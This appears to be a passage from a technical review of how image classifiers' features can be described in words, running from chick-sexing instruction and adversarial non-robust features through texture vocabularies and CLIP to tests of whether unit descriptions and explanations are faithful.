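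For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 published photographs of chicks' genitals, and he circled a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Comparing the circled areas, the researchers noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him sketches of this difference.

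They then asked students and staff at two universities, none of whom knew anything about chick sexing, to classify the 18 photographs. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet of instructions. The sheet explained where to find the bead and compared the male's to a ball or a watermelon and the female's to an upside-down pine tree or something flat, with sketches of each. Everyone classified the photographs again in a new order. Five professionals also took the test.

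| | Correct on the 18 photographs | Correct if rare types count less |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| The same novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who received no instructions got slightly worse on their second attempt, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 photographs, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the rule describes something the professionals use, rather than just happening to give the right answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because anyone who judges the bead will go wrong on a photograph in which a concave bead looks convex.

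A more serious weakness is that the researchers worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so the 84% may overstate how well it would work on new ones. They also didn't randomly assign people to the two groups; the instructed novices were all at one university and the others at another. The novices' higher scores don't make them better chick sexers than the professionals, because the photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and professionals normally handle a live chick and can press on the bead to see its shape change.

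Still, a minute of instruction had a large effect on a task said to take years to learn. Much of the skill could be explained but had not been. The professionals could point to the right place, and some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered ever seeing a simple diagram like the ones on the sheet. The sheet combined words with sketches, so the study cannot show how well the words would have worked alone.

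The rule did not cover every case. The professionals reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months, then spent years learning rare types in which the shape of the bead is not apparent. One of them said there were 45 such types for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest an album of these cases with the important features marked, which would again combine pictures with directions on where to look.

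The rule probably worked so well because it depends on a difference in kind. A convex edge stays convex from almost any viewpoint, and people notice such differences easily, but they are slow and inaccurate at judging amounts, such as length or degree of curvature. Biederman and Shiffrar give another example from military training. In a set of seven tanks, those whose turrets were completely rounded at the rear belonged to the Warsaw Pact and the others to NATO, so one sentence is enough to sort them all. Many differences in texture are differences in amount, such as how fine, dense or regular a surface is, so a single sentence would probably help less in telling textures apart.

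### Features that people cannot see

No instructions can help people see a feature that they cannot perceive. The best evidence for such features comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these alterations work by changing patterns that really help identify the class.

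They define a feature as a function f that gives each image a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correct label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

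E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose the darkness of an animal's fur has a usefulness of 0.6, and small changes to the pixels can lower this by at most 0.1. Its usefulness under attack is then 0.5, so it is a robust feature. A faint pixel pattern might have a usefulness of 0.3, which small changes can lower by up to 0.5. The pattern is useful but non-robust, because its usefulness under attack is −0.2 and it then indicates the wrong class.

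To test whether classifiers can learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a trained classifier put it in a wrong class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the result looks mislabeled, like a photograph of a dog labeled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these images alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

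| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered so that each class always moves to the same wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and fail the test. To do well, it has to learn the faint pattern that the alteration added, and that pattern must also appear in real photographs of cats.

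Goh (2019) qualified the result in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showing that when the wrong class is random, faint traces of visible features can leak into the altered images. These traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. They don't affect the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust part. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but pointed out that a network trained on such mixtures would have failed the test in the last row.

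Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. These seem to be bugs, or quirks of a particular network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never denied that such bugs exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, have since measured the mix of bugs and shared features by checking whether an alteration also affects separately trained copies of the network. On CIFAR-10, many of the weakest successful alterations were bugs, while most of the stronger ones changed features that the copies shared. The bugs were also fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the examples built not to transfer returned to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples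 kept the wrong one.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts a feature as real only if it is useful under several ways of training a network. On images that contained only non-robust features, a network trained with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached on the original images. A diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, kept 14.1%. For robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The results are good evidence that these features reveal little about objects in general, but a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on them still has to mention them.

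Researchers also still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that these examples may result largely from superposition, in which features share neurons. In small test networks, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the networks could be fooled. In ResNet18, a full-sized classifier, they showed only the reverse: training against adversarial examples changes the amount of superposition. If they are right, some alterations that seem to be features people can't see may be interference between features people can see. Better methods of separating features could then make these alterations easier to describe.

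Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as classifiers rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier, and that the remedy is to train classifiers differently. Their experiment shows that these features are enough to classify many photographs, but not how much an ordinary classifier depends on them when visible features are also available. The conclusion is also slightly too strong, because people can understand the sentence "Part of this score came from a pixel pattern that you cannot see," and it could be true of the classifier. That explanation could warn someone not to trust a prediction, but it would not help them find the pattern in another image.

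## Describing texture in existing words

One word is rarely enough to specify a texture, but several together might be. In *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013), Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues looked for a small set of English adjectives that would cover most textures. They chose 47 and collected matching photographs. Researchers still use the resulting Describable Textures Dataset to test how well models handle texture words. De Paolis and colleagues took their 47 human classes from it.

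### Forty-seven adjectives

Cimpoi and colleagues began with the 98 words that Bhushan and colleagues had sorted into clusters. They left out words for the shape of a surface, such as "corrugated", and words that need not refer to anything visible, such as "messy". They then merged words with similar meanings, such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed". The final list includes "banded", "cobwebbed", "freckled" and "zigzagged".

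The researchers searched Google and Flickr for examples of each adjective. Online workers, who had a definition and examples of right and wrong matches, voted on which photographs matched, and the researchers kept 120 per adjective. Workers then marked which other adjectives fitted each photograph, since marble can be veined, stratified and cracked at once.

This procedure favours textures that words fit well. A photograph was included only if a search for the adjective found it and the voters approved it, so textures without a name were unlikely to be included. The adjectives also leave out colour and amount, so "striped" covers both a zebra and a pinstriped suit.

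The adjectives still preserve a good deal of information. Cimpoi and colleagues trained a classifier for each adjective. Another classifier, given only the 47 resulting scores for each image, identified the material in 53.1% of photographs from a set covering ten materials, including wood and paper. Accuracy was 63.3% with measurements taken directly from the image.

One adjective carries too little information to separate many similar classes. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of 200 bird species takes about 7.6 bits, while one of 47 adjectives carries at most 5.6. Two different adjectives are enough in principle, because there are 1,081 possible pairs, or about 10.1 bits.

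Disagreement between speakers lowers these figures. Suppose a speaker uses the adjective that the listener expects half the time, and otherwise uses any of the other 46 at random. Each adjective then carries only

log₂ 47 − 1 − ½ · log₂ 46 ≈ 1.8 bits

and the speaker needs at least five of them to pick out a species. People agreed on texture terms far less than half the time in Brown and Lindsey's naming study, but their choices weren't random either, and a near-synonym still conveys something. Adjectives also overlap, since many banded things are striped too, so a second word usually adds less than the first.

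### From adjectives to phrases

*Describing Textures using Natural Language* added written descriptions to the collection. Five online workers saw each photograph with its category and described it in at least five words, with no upper limit. One description of a coiled texture reads "spiralled, rounded, thick, light colour, rope type". The researchers removed irrelevant descriptions and dropped two categories, "freckled" and "potholed", because most of those photographs showed faces and roads. This left 5,369 images and 24,697 descriptions.

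Splitting the descriptions at the commas gave 22,435 different phrases, but only 655 occurred at least ten times in the training images. These frequent phrases averaged 1.2 words, compared with 3.9 for all phrases. People seem to share a set of short terms, while most of their longer, more exact phrases are one-offs. Most of the tests used only these 655 phrases, so they covered single words more than elaborate descriptions.

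The researchers compared three ways of linking images to phrases. A classifier based on ResNet101 gave each of the 655 phrases a probability. A captioning model wrote a description word by word. A joint-embedding model placed images and phrases as points in the same space, with matching pairs close together. For an image I, a phrase P that fits it and a phrase P′ that doesn't, training penalised the joint-embedding model by

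max(0, 1 + d(I, P) − d(I, P′))

where d is the squared distance. If the right phrase is at 0.5 and the wrong one at 0.9, the penalty is 0.6. It disappears once the wrong phrase is at least 1 farther away than the right one.

Of the joint-embedding model's top five phrases for each image, 42% were ones people had used to describe it, compared with 34% for the classifier. The captioning model's descriptions overlapped less with people's than the joint-embedding model's phrases did, but they were more fluent and covered both colour and pattern.

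One test comes close to measuring whether a description identifies its texture. The models were given one person's full description and ranked about 1,300 test images by how well they matched it. The best model's average value of 1/rank was 0.14, the same as if the right image had always come seventh. A few first places raise that average a lot, so the right image probably ranked much lower in a typical case. A person might do better with the same description, because the models had trouble combining its words.

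### Attaching colours to patterns

To study how models combine words, the researchers recoloured ten patterns, including dots, swirls and stripes, in every ordered pair of 11 colours. This produced 1,100 images with known descriptions. For queries such as "pink dots", the models ranked a mix of images that fitted the query and images that nearly did. If 100 images fit a query, the score is the percentage of the model's top 100 that fit. Wu and Maji (2022) repeated the tests with CLIP in *How well does CLIP understand texture?*

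| Query | Images that don't fit | Joint-embedding model | CLIP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pink dots" | Other dots on a pink background | 46.5 | 38.0 | 50 |
| "Pink background" | Pink patterns on other backgrounds | 52.0 | 60.2 | 50 |
| "Pink dots" | Pink stripes, or dots of other colours | 41.7 | 45.2 | 7.4 |
| "Pink and green" | Images with only one of the colours | 27.4 | 55.2 | 5.3 |

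Both models can find images that contain pink and dots, but neither can reliably tell whether the dots are pink. Wu and Maji attribute CLIP's errors to a bias towards the foreground. Whether the query asked for pink dots or a pink background, about 60% of the images that CLIP ranked in the top half had a pink background. Perhaps CLIP ranks images higher when more of the picture is pink, as it is when the background is pink. This simpler explanation fits the scores at least as well as a foreground bias does.

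This failure limits how well combinations of words can describe texture. "Black bars on orange" and "orange bars on black" use the same words for two different textures. A person easily understands both, but a model may not, so anyone who uses the model to check whether a description fits an image may reject a good description or accept a bad one.

### Captions for what a classifier has learned

The same phrases can describe a classifier. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* took a network that classifies images by texture statistics. For each class, it adjusted an image to maximize the probability the network gave that class. The joint-embedding model then listed the phrases closest to this image. For the tiger lily, the list included "black", "red", "white" and "dotted".

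The images come from the network itself, so they are better evidence of what it responds to than a photograph of a lily would be. The words are less reliable because they come from a model that couldn't distinguish pink dots from dots on a pink background, and the list doesn't specify which of its colours belongs to the dots. The researchers judged the lists by eye and didn't test whether a person could use one to recognise a tiger lily.

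The texture-only bird classifier mentioned earlier, which was 28.5% accurate, used the same phrases. The phrase classifier scored each photograph on all 655 phrases, and a linear model predicted the species from those scores. Adding the phrases to the bird dataset's expert attributes consistently improved accuracy, so general texture words seem to capture something the experts' list misses, though a score for "dotted" may contain more information than the word does.

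### How well CLIP knows texture words

Wu and Maji also tested how often CLIP matched photographs from the Describable Textures Dataset to the right adjective. Accuracy ranged from 40.7% to 53.3%, depending on the version of CLIP and the wording of the prompt, compared with about 2% for guessing. These figures somewhat understate CLIP's ability, because the test counts an answer as wrong if CLIP picks a second adjective that also fits.

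When the prompt included the 20 phrases that people had used most often for each category, the accuracy of one version rose from 41.1% to 54.8%. The phrases for "gauzy" included "sheer", "see through", "netted" and "airy", but also "curtains", so some of the gain may have come from recognising objects.

CLIP's accuracy on materials varies widely. It named the material in up to 93.6% of photographs in the ten-material set that Cimpoi and colleagues used, although Wu and Maji suspect that some of these photographs were in CLIP's training data. On a different collection, *One-shot recognition of any material anywhere using contrastive learning with physics-based rendering* (2022) reports 30% for CLIP and 50% for a small network trained on that collection. Its photographs often show several materials, and CLIP may have based its answer on the wrong one.

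Wu and Maji compared the names of bird species with descriptions built from each species' 15 most distinctive attributes, such as "white belly" and "black nape".

| Text given to CLIP for each of 200 species | Right species ranked first | Right species in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | 51.8% | 91.0% |
| Common name and 15 attributes | 50.2% | 91.3% |
| Scientific name | 6.6% | 24.9% |
| Scientific name and 15 attributes | 14.3% | 56.6% |
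| "Bird" and 15 attributes | 12.1% | 52.3% |

The last row best shows how well the words work without a name. Fifteen attributes of colour, shape and pattern narrowed 200 species to a shortlist of ten that included the right one about half the time, but they identified the exact species only about one time in eight. When CLIP already had the common name, the attributes did not improve its results.

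### Newer vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images have improved since then. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) tested whether several of them could recognise a texture without having to name it. Each model saw four panels and had to say which of the last three showed the same texture or material as the first. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

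| | Flat texture, new shape, black background | Flat texture, new shape, patterned background | Material on a new object in new lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 88% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 88% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 82% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 64% | 62% |
| People | 99% | 98% | 93% |

The models did worse when the background also had a pattern, and their explanations sometimes mixed properties of the background with those of the texture, a problem similar to the one with pink dots. A network trained for the task scored 100% on the flat textures, so those images contained enough information to do it. All four models are now old, and current ones may well do better. But *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that vision-language models still fail to judge the slant of a surface from its texture, a task that depends more on judging amounts than on telling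 kinds apart.

Eppel and colleagues also tested how much a verbal description preserves, using shapes rather than textures. One model described each panel separately, and a second had to find the match from the descriptions alone. With plainly coloured shapes, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 84% of the time from descriptions and 90% from images. With patterned shapes and backgrounds, it was right 68% of the time from descriptions and 58% from images. Eppel and colleagues conclude that the model's descriptions leave out little of what it represents internally. The test supports this only weakly, because a rough description is often enough to choose among three shapes.

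### Classification by description

A model can also use descriptions to make the classification itself, which would seem to guarantee that the words explain the result. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 for useful features for distinguishing each class in a photo. CLIP then measured how well each of these descriptors matched the image, and the class score was the average:

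s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x)

Here D(c) is the set of descriptors for class c, and φ(d, x) measures how well descriptor d matches image x. If "stripes" matches a photograph at 0.30 and "claws" at 0.24, the score for "tiger" is their average, 0.27. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, and a reader can see which descriptors contributed most.

With one version of CLIP, Menon and Vondrick's method raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet and from 41.4% to 44.3% on the Describable Textures Dataset. On 200 bird species, accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 52.6%. Descriptions helped most with things that CLIP had never seen. With descriptions, CLIP recognized every image of Wordle, a word game that became popular after CLIP was trained. Given only the name, it recognized none.

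Some of GPT-3's descriptors were wrong. It described the taste and smell of jackfruit, and for "Vespa", the scooter, it described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. CLIP also mistakenly included two chow chows among its best matches for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur".

That last example also shows a weakness in the method's explanations. Each descriptor includes the name of the class, so a photograph may match "hen, which has feathers" because it matches "hen". The bar next to "feathers" would then be high even if CLIP had ignored the feathers.

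### Random words that work as well

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the descriptors' meaning mattered. They gave every class the same random selection of GPT-3's descriptors and then replaced the descriptors with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m".

| Text added to the class name | Average of eight datasets | Birds | Describable Textures |
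|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 51.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for that class | 58.6% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| The same descriptors for every class | 58.2% | 52.6% | 43.4% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% | 52.4% | 43.2% |

Descriptors that were the same for every class gave most of the improvement, even though they cannot be a reason for choosing one class over another. Roth and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to averaging, since scores from many slightly different prompts are steadier than the score from a single prompt. On textures, random words gave no gain, and real descriptors gave less than a percentage point. This makes it more likely that the much larger gain from Wu and Maji's 20 phrases came from their meaning.

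The class name was always present in these tests and could account for most of the results. Yan, Wang and colleagues left it out in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They scored each image against a list of attributes and trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 random phrases as attributes, such as "boy champagne", the classifier distinguished 200 bird species as accurately as it did with 512 descriptions from GPT-3, such as "bright red head and breast". With 256, the random phrases did only slightly worse.

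The reason is geometrical. Suppose CLIP summarised an image in just two numbers, 3 and 4, and the phrase "boy champagne" corresponded to the direction (1, 1) and "foot loud" to (1, −1). The image's scores on the phrases would be 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 − 4 = −1. Half the sum of the scores is 3 and half their difference is 4, so the scores preserve both of the original numbers. The phrases could mean anything, as long as their directions differ. The version of CLIP that Yan and colleagues used summarises an image in 512 numbers. The directions of random phrases are probably nearly at right angles to each other, so about 512 phrases are enough to preserve nearly all of the information.

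High accuracy is no evidence that the words in such a classifier describe what the model uses. When a model built on 512 descriptions identifies a cardinal and "bright red head" contributes most, people commonly read that phrase as the reason. But a model built on random phrases could be just as accurate, and the phrase that contributes most might be "boy champagne". The same doubt applies to the bird classifier built on 655 texture phrases.

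The meaning of the words evidently affects the result when the list is short, because random phrases did much worse when there were only 64. Yan and colleagues searched for short lists that worked well. They trained a small set of vectors to classify the images, with a penalty that kept the vectors close to those of real descriptions, and then replaced each vector with the nearest description. With 32 descriptions, the classifier chose the right species out of 200 for 60.3% of birds.

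A person might not be able to identify birds from the same 32 descriptions. People usually answer yes or no to "bright red head", while CLIP gives a graded score that can also reflect the bird's shape or surroundings. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 256 kinds of bird. Eight of CLIP's scores gave 31.7% accuracy, compared with 4.0% for eight yes-or-no labels assigned by people. The comparison is loose because the labels came from a different list of attributes, but the gap is large. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) also reports problems with how CLIP handles fine-grained descriptors, so a high score may not mean the feature is there.

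### Evolving a vocabulary

GPT-3 can only describe a class that people have written about. Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, in *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*, look for descriptions when nobody has supplied a name or a vocabulary. Their method starts from photographs sorted into numbered classes and a bank of random attribute lists. As in classification by description, a class's score is the average of CLIP's matches, but without the class name. The search then repeats these steps:

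1. Draw several lists for one class from the bank and arrange them from worst to best.
2. Show them to a language model, Llama 2, which writes a new list.
3. Use CLIP to classify the training photographs with the new list.
4. Add the new list to the bank if it reduces the errors.

The first round separates each class from everything else, including unrelated images, so that the lists at least fit their classes. The second round separates closely related classes from one another. For the greenleaf manzanita, a shrub, an early list included "dark green leaves" and "a boom for lifting vehicles". The final list included "smooth, shiny bark" and "wiry, drooping branches", but no longer included green leaves, which the other manzanitas also have.

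The table gives accuracy on five groups of related species and on two sets of imaginary objects, which an image generator produced from made-up words such as "kiki" and "bouba".

| | GPT-3's description, no name | Name only | Name and description | Evolved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichens (6 species) | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Wrasses (5) | 24% | 28% | 36% | 42% |
| Wild ryes (5) | 30% | 32% | 30% | 52% |
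| Manzanitas (5) | 22% | 20% | 26% | 50% |
| Bulrushes (5) | 22% | 26% | 22% | 36% |
| Imaginary objects, set 1 | 21.4% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 78.9% |
| Imaginary objects, set 2 | 20.1% | 43.7% | 41.7% | 59.2% |

Guessing would give 17% for the lichens and 20% for the other species, so GPT-3's descriptions were of little use without the names. The evolved lists did better in every row, but the search for them used labelled photographs of the same classes, an advantage the other methods in the table lacked. The species results are also imprecise. The percentages imply only about ten test photographs per species, and in a 2024 preprint Chiquier and colleagues had reported 58% for the manzanitas instead of 50%. Still, an improvement in all seven rows is unlikely to be chance.

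Some of the lists would probably help a person. The one for golden hair lichen includes "wispy, feathery foliage" and "twigs covered in hoar frost", comparisons that convey a texture with no name of its own. Others probably wouldn't help, such as the list for a different lichen, which includes "elephant hide" but also "biotite gneiss", a rock few readers could picture. The search favors any words that make CLIP more accurate, whether or not people would understand them in the same way, and Chiquier and colleagues didn't test the lists on people.

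Even a list that describes a plant badly can reveal how the classifier works. For squirreltail, a grass, the search returned the names of other plants, including "creosote bush" and "teddy bear cholla". Squirreltail is the only one of the five wild ryes that commonly grows in very dry places, and the plants on the list grow in deserts. The list would barely help anyone recognise the grass, but someone deciding whether to trust the classifier could learn from it that the classifier probably relies on the surroundings and may fail on a squirreltail in a garden.

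## Testing whether a description names what the classifier used

A phrase can describe a photograph well and have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. The first systems that explained classifications in sentences didn't try to rule this out. Hendricks and colleagues trained theirs on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with five sentences that people had written about it. Their two demands, truth to the image and specificity to the class, each have a term in the training loss:

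loss = −log p(human sentence | image, class) − λ · p(class | new sentence)

The first term is small when the system gives a high probability to the words people used for that photograph. For the second term, the system writes its own sentence, and a separate classifier guesses the species from that sentence without seeing the image. λ sets how much this guess counts. If "a black bird" gives the bronzed cowbird a probability of 0.05 and "a black bird with a bright red eye" gives it 0.60, training favours the second description.

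The sentence classifier was trained on the human descriptions and named the right species for 22% of new ones. This is far better than guessing (0.5%), but it means that an ordinary one-sentence description usually doesn't identify a bird's species. The people who wrote the descriptions weren't trying to tell species apart. The classifier was right for 59% of the system's own sentences, but the system was trained using this same classifier.

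Two experienced bird watchers then ranked five sentences for each of 91 photographs, with 1 as the best. The full system's average rank was 2.78. A version given only the species name, which therefore produced the same sentence for every photograph of a species, came second with 2.92. A version given only the photograph averaged 3.11. Random ranking would average 3, so the experts' preference for the full system was slight.

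None of this tests faithfulness. The system receives the bird classifier's image features and a label, but the loss doesn't reward it for naming the features that produced the label. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", its sentence mentioned colours that the swallow didn't have. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, make the general objection that a system trained on human explanations learns what the annotators would have said.

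### Describing a single unit

Another approach starts from the network's activations. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes a short description of any unit in a vision model:

1. Find the 15 images that activate the unit most, and mark the regions where it is most active.
2. Use a captioning model to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would use the description d for what these regions E have in common.
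3. Use a language model to estimate p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all.
4. Choose the description with the highest pointwise mutual information, log p(d | E) − log p(d).

Both models learned from about 60,000 descriptions, which three people each wrote for some 20,000 units in seven networks. The last step is there because people often play safe. Suppose a unit responds to plaid cloth:

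| | "Similar patterns" | "Plaid patterns" |
|---|---|---|
| p(d \| E) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| p(d) | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | 2 | 50 |
| Mutual information (log₂ of the ratio) | 1.0 | 5.6 |

People would use the safe phrase four times as often for these regions, but they would also use it for many other units. "Plaid patterns" is 50 times as likely for these regions as elsewhere, so it ranks higher.

In practice MILAN favours specific phrases less strongly than the pure rule does. The pure rule produces clumsy phrases because it penalises common words such as "the", so Hernandez and colleagues multiply the second term by 0.2 and choose among 50 phrases that the captioning model already rates as probable. With that weight, "similar patterns" scores −1.7 and "plaid patterns" −2.3, so MILAN now picks the more general phrase. To score higher than another phrase, one that is 100 times rarer now has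 to be at least 40% as likely for the regions in question. This may be one reason MILAN sometimes gives vague answers.

The researchers left one network out of MILAN's training data at a time and compared MILAN's descriptions with people's using BERTScore. This measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and identical texts score 1.

| Network left out | Label from a fixed list | Most probable caption | MILAN |
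|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on objects | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, trained on places | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, trained on objects | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, trained on places | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN comes first in every row, but Hernandez and colleagues call the test a sanity check, not direct evidence that the descriptions are useful. They also show some failures. MILAN called brass instruments "noodle dishes", described one unit only as "similar color patterns", and sometimes described what surrounded the marked regions.

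### Testing a unit's description

People's agreement with a description shows that it fits the images they saw, which were the few that activate the unit most. *CoSy* (2024) tests the description on new images. It uses an image generator to make pictures from the description, then compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on random photographs. The first of its two scores is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The second is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on random photographs. *LINE* (2026), a method that improves descriptions over several rounds, uses the same two scores.

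A description that is too coarse can still score fairly well on this test. Suppose a unit responds only to fine stripes, its description is "stripes", and half of the generated pictures show fine stripes. Those pictures always activate the unit more than a random photograph does, and the rest do so half the time, so the first score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A low score may also come from the generator rather than the description, for example if it draws "lace-like markings" incorrectly.

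*WeNLEX* (2026) applies the idea to whole explanations of chest X-ray classifications. It turns each explanation back into an image and measures how far the classifier's features for that image are from those for the original X-ray. It also checks the result against the classifier's own prediction, right or wrong, instead of the correct diagnosis. This ties the text to the classifier much more closely than comparison with a doctor's report would, but a text could still pass if the image generator turns it into something other than what a person would take it to mean.

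Researchers can also delete the units that a description picks out. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with random names in the corner and 69.9% on photographs without this misleading text. MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 units mentioned text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while applying the same procedure to all units raised it by less than one point. The descriptions therefore helped identify units that caused errors, though writing is one of the easiest features to name.

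In a similar experiment more relevant to texture, the researchers deleted units from an ordinary ResNet18. Accuracy fell fastest when the deleted units' descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions, and faster than when the units were chosen at random. But units described by adjectives are most common in the early layers, where damage may spread further through the network regardless of what the units detect.

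Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, used MILAN to explain single decisions. They traced a ResNet18's class score back through the network to find the ten most influential units, looked up MILAN's description of each, and noted where in the image the unit was active. GPT-4 turned this list into a paragraph. For an image of a coral reef, the paragraph mentioned aquatic life, water and "similar color patterns".

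They then asked people to act on the explanations. In one test, people covered the parts of the image that the explanation mentioned, up to half of the image's area. In another, they covered everything except those parts. In a third, they picked up to five units from a list of MILAN's descriptions, and the researchers switched those units off. The table shows how often the predicted class changed.

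| | Mentioned parts covered (higher is better) | Everything else covered (lower is better) | Chosen units switched off (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Model trained on human explanations | 60% | 84% | 19% |
| Pipeline using MILAN | 88% | 66% | 66% |

The last column gives little evidence that the words are accurate, because the explanation and the list used the same descriptions and people could match them. If MILAN had called the "water" unit "zebra" in both places, people would have switched off the same unit with the same result. The test does show that the prose explanations still included the influential units. The first two columns depend on what the words mean, because people had to find the features in the image. But the pipeline's explanations were also much longer than the others and gave positions, so people had more to cover.

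### Finding the features behind one decision

Many other tests only measure how well a text matches the photograph. Sammani and Deligiannis's method shows why this is a problem. They trained a small network to convert the name of each ImageNet class into that class's weights in the classifier. The network can then convert any other phrase into the same space, and the phrase's similarity to the classifier's activations for an image guides a language model as it writes an explanation. In one of their examples, a classifier mistook a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and the explanation attributes the mistake to a bright red glow.

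For a ResNet-50, these explanations matched the photographs better than those from trained systems, scoring 30.6 on a CLIP-based measure against about 28.5. But the method generates several explanations and keeps the one with the highest CLIP score, which gives it an advantage on this measure. The researchers also generated an image from each explanation and compared the classifier's activations for that image with those for the original. This test relies more directly on the classifier, and on it their method did about as well as the others for the ResNet-50 (0.71 against 0.70 to 0.71) and worse for DINOv2 (0.31 against 0.35 to 0.36).

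Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, try to separate the features that matter from the rest of the image before choosing any words. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, had explained a "cat" prediction with "cushions", because the photograph contained cushions. Their own method, TEXTER, gave "whisker spots". It works in four steps:

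1. Encode the classifier's activations with a sparse autoencoder and estimate how much each entry contributed to the class score, by raising the entries gradually from zero to their actual values and adding up the effects.
2. Take the six entries that contributed most and synthesise a "concept image" that activates them as strongly as possible.
3. Convert the classifier's activations for the concept image into CLIP's space, using a linear map trained on ordinary photographs.
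4. Compare the result with 130 candidate phrases, of which a language model wrote 100 from the class name and a vision-language model wrote 30 from the photograph. Return the closest few.

A ResNet-50 gave the concept images their original label 83% of the time, and a vision transformer did so 99% of the time. Without the autoencoder, the transformer's rate was 11%. This check is useful but limited, because an image optimised to activate the entries that raise a class's score would be expected to get that label.

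The scores for the words are less convincing. TEXTER's phrases matched the concept images better than Text-To-Concept's did, while Text-To-Concept's matched the original photographs better, so each method did best on the images it had used to choose its words. In a fairer test, the researchers used a segmentation model to find the region each phrase refers to, then added these regions to a blank image or deleted them from the photograph. For a ResNet-50, the average class score during insertion was 0.490 with TEXTER's phrases and 0.482 with phrases picked at random from the candidates. During deletion, where lower is better, the score was 0.280 with TEXTER's phrases and 0.300 with random ones. TEXTER did better with all five classifiers, but mostly by small margins.

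Yamauchi and colleagues point out that this test can't separate "cat body" from "striped pattern", because both phrases refer to nearly the same pixels. The test is therefore least informative for textures, which usually cover the whole object.

### Measuring a phrase's effect on the class score

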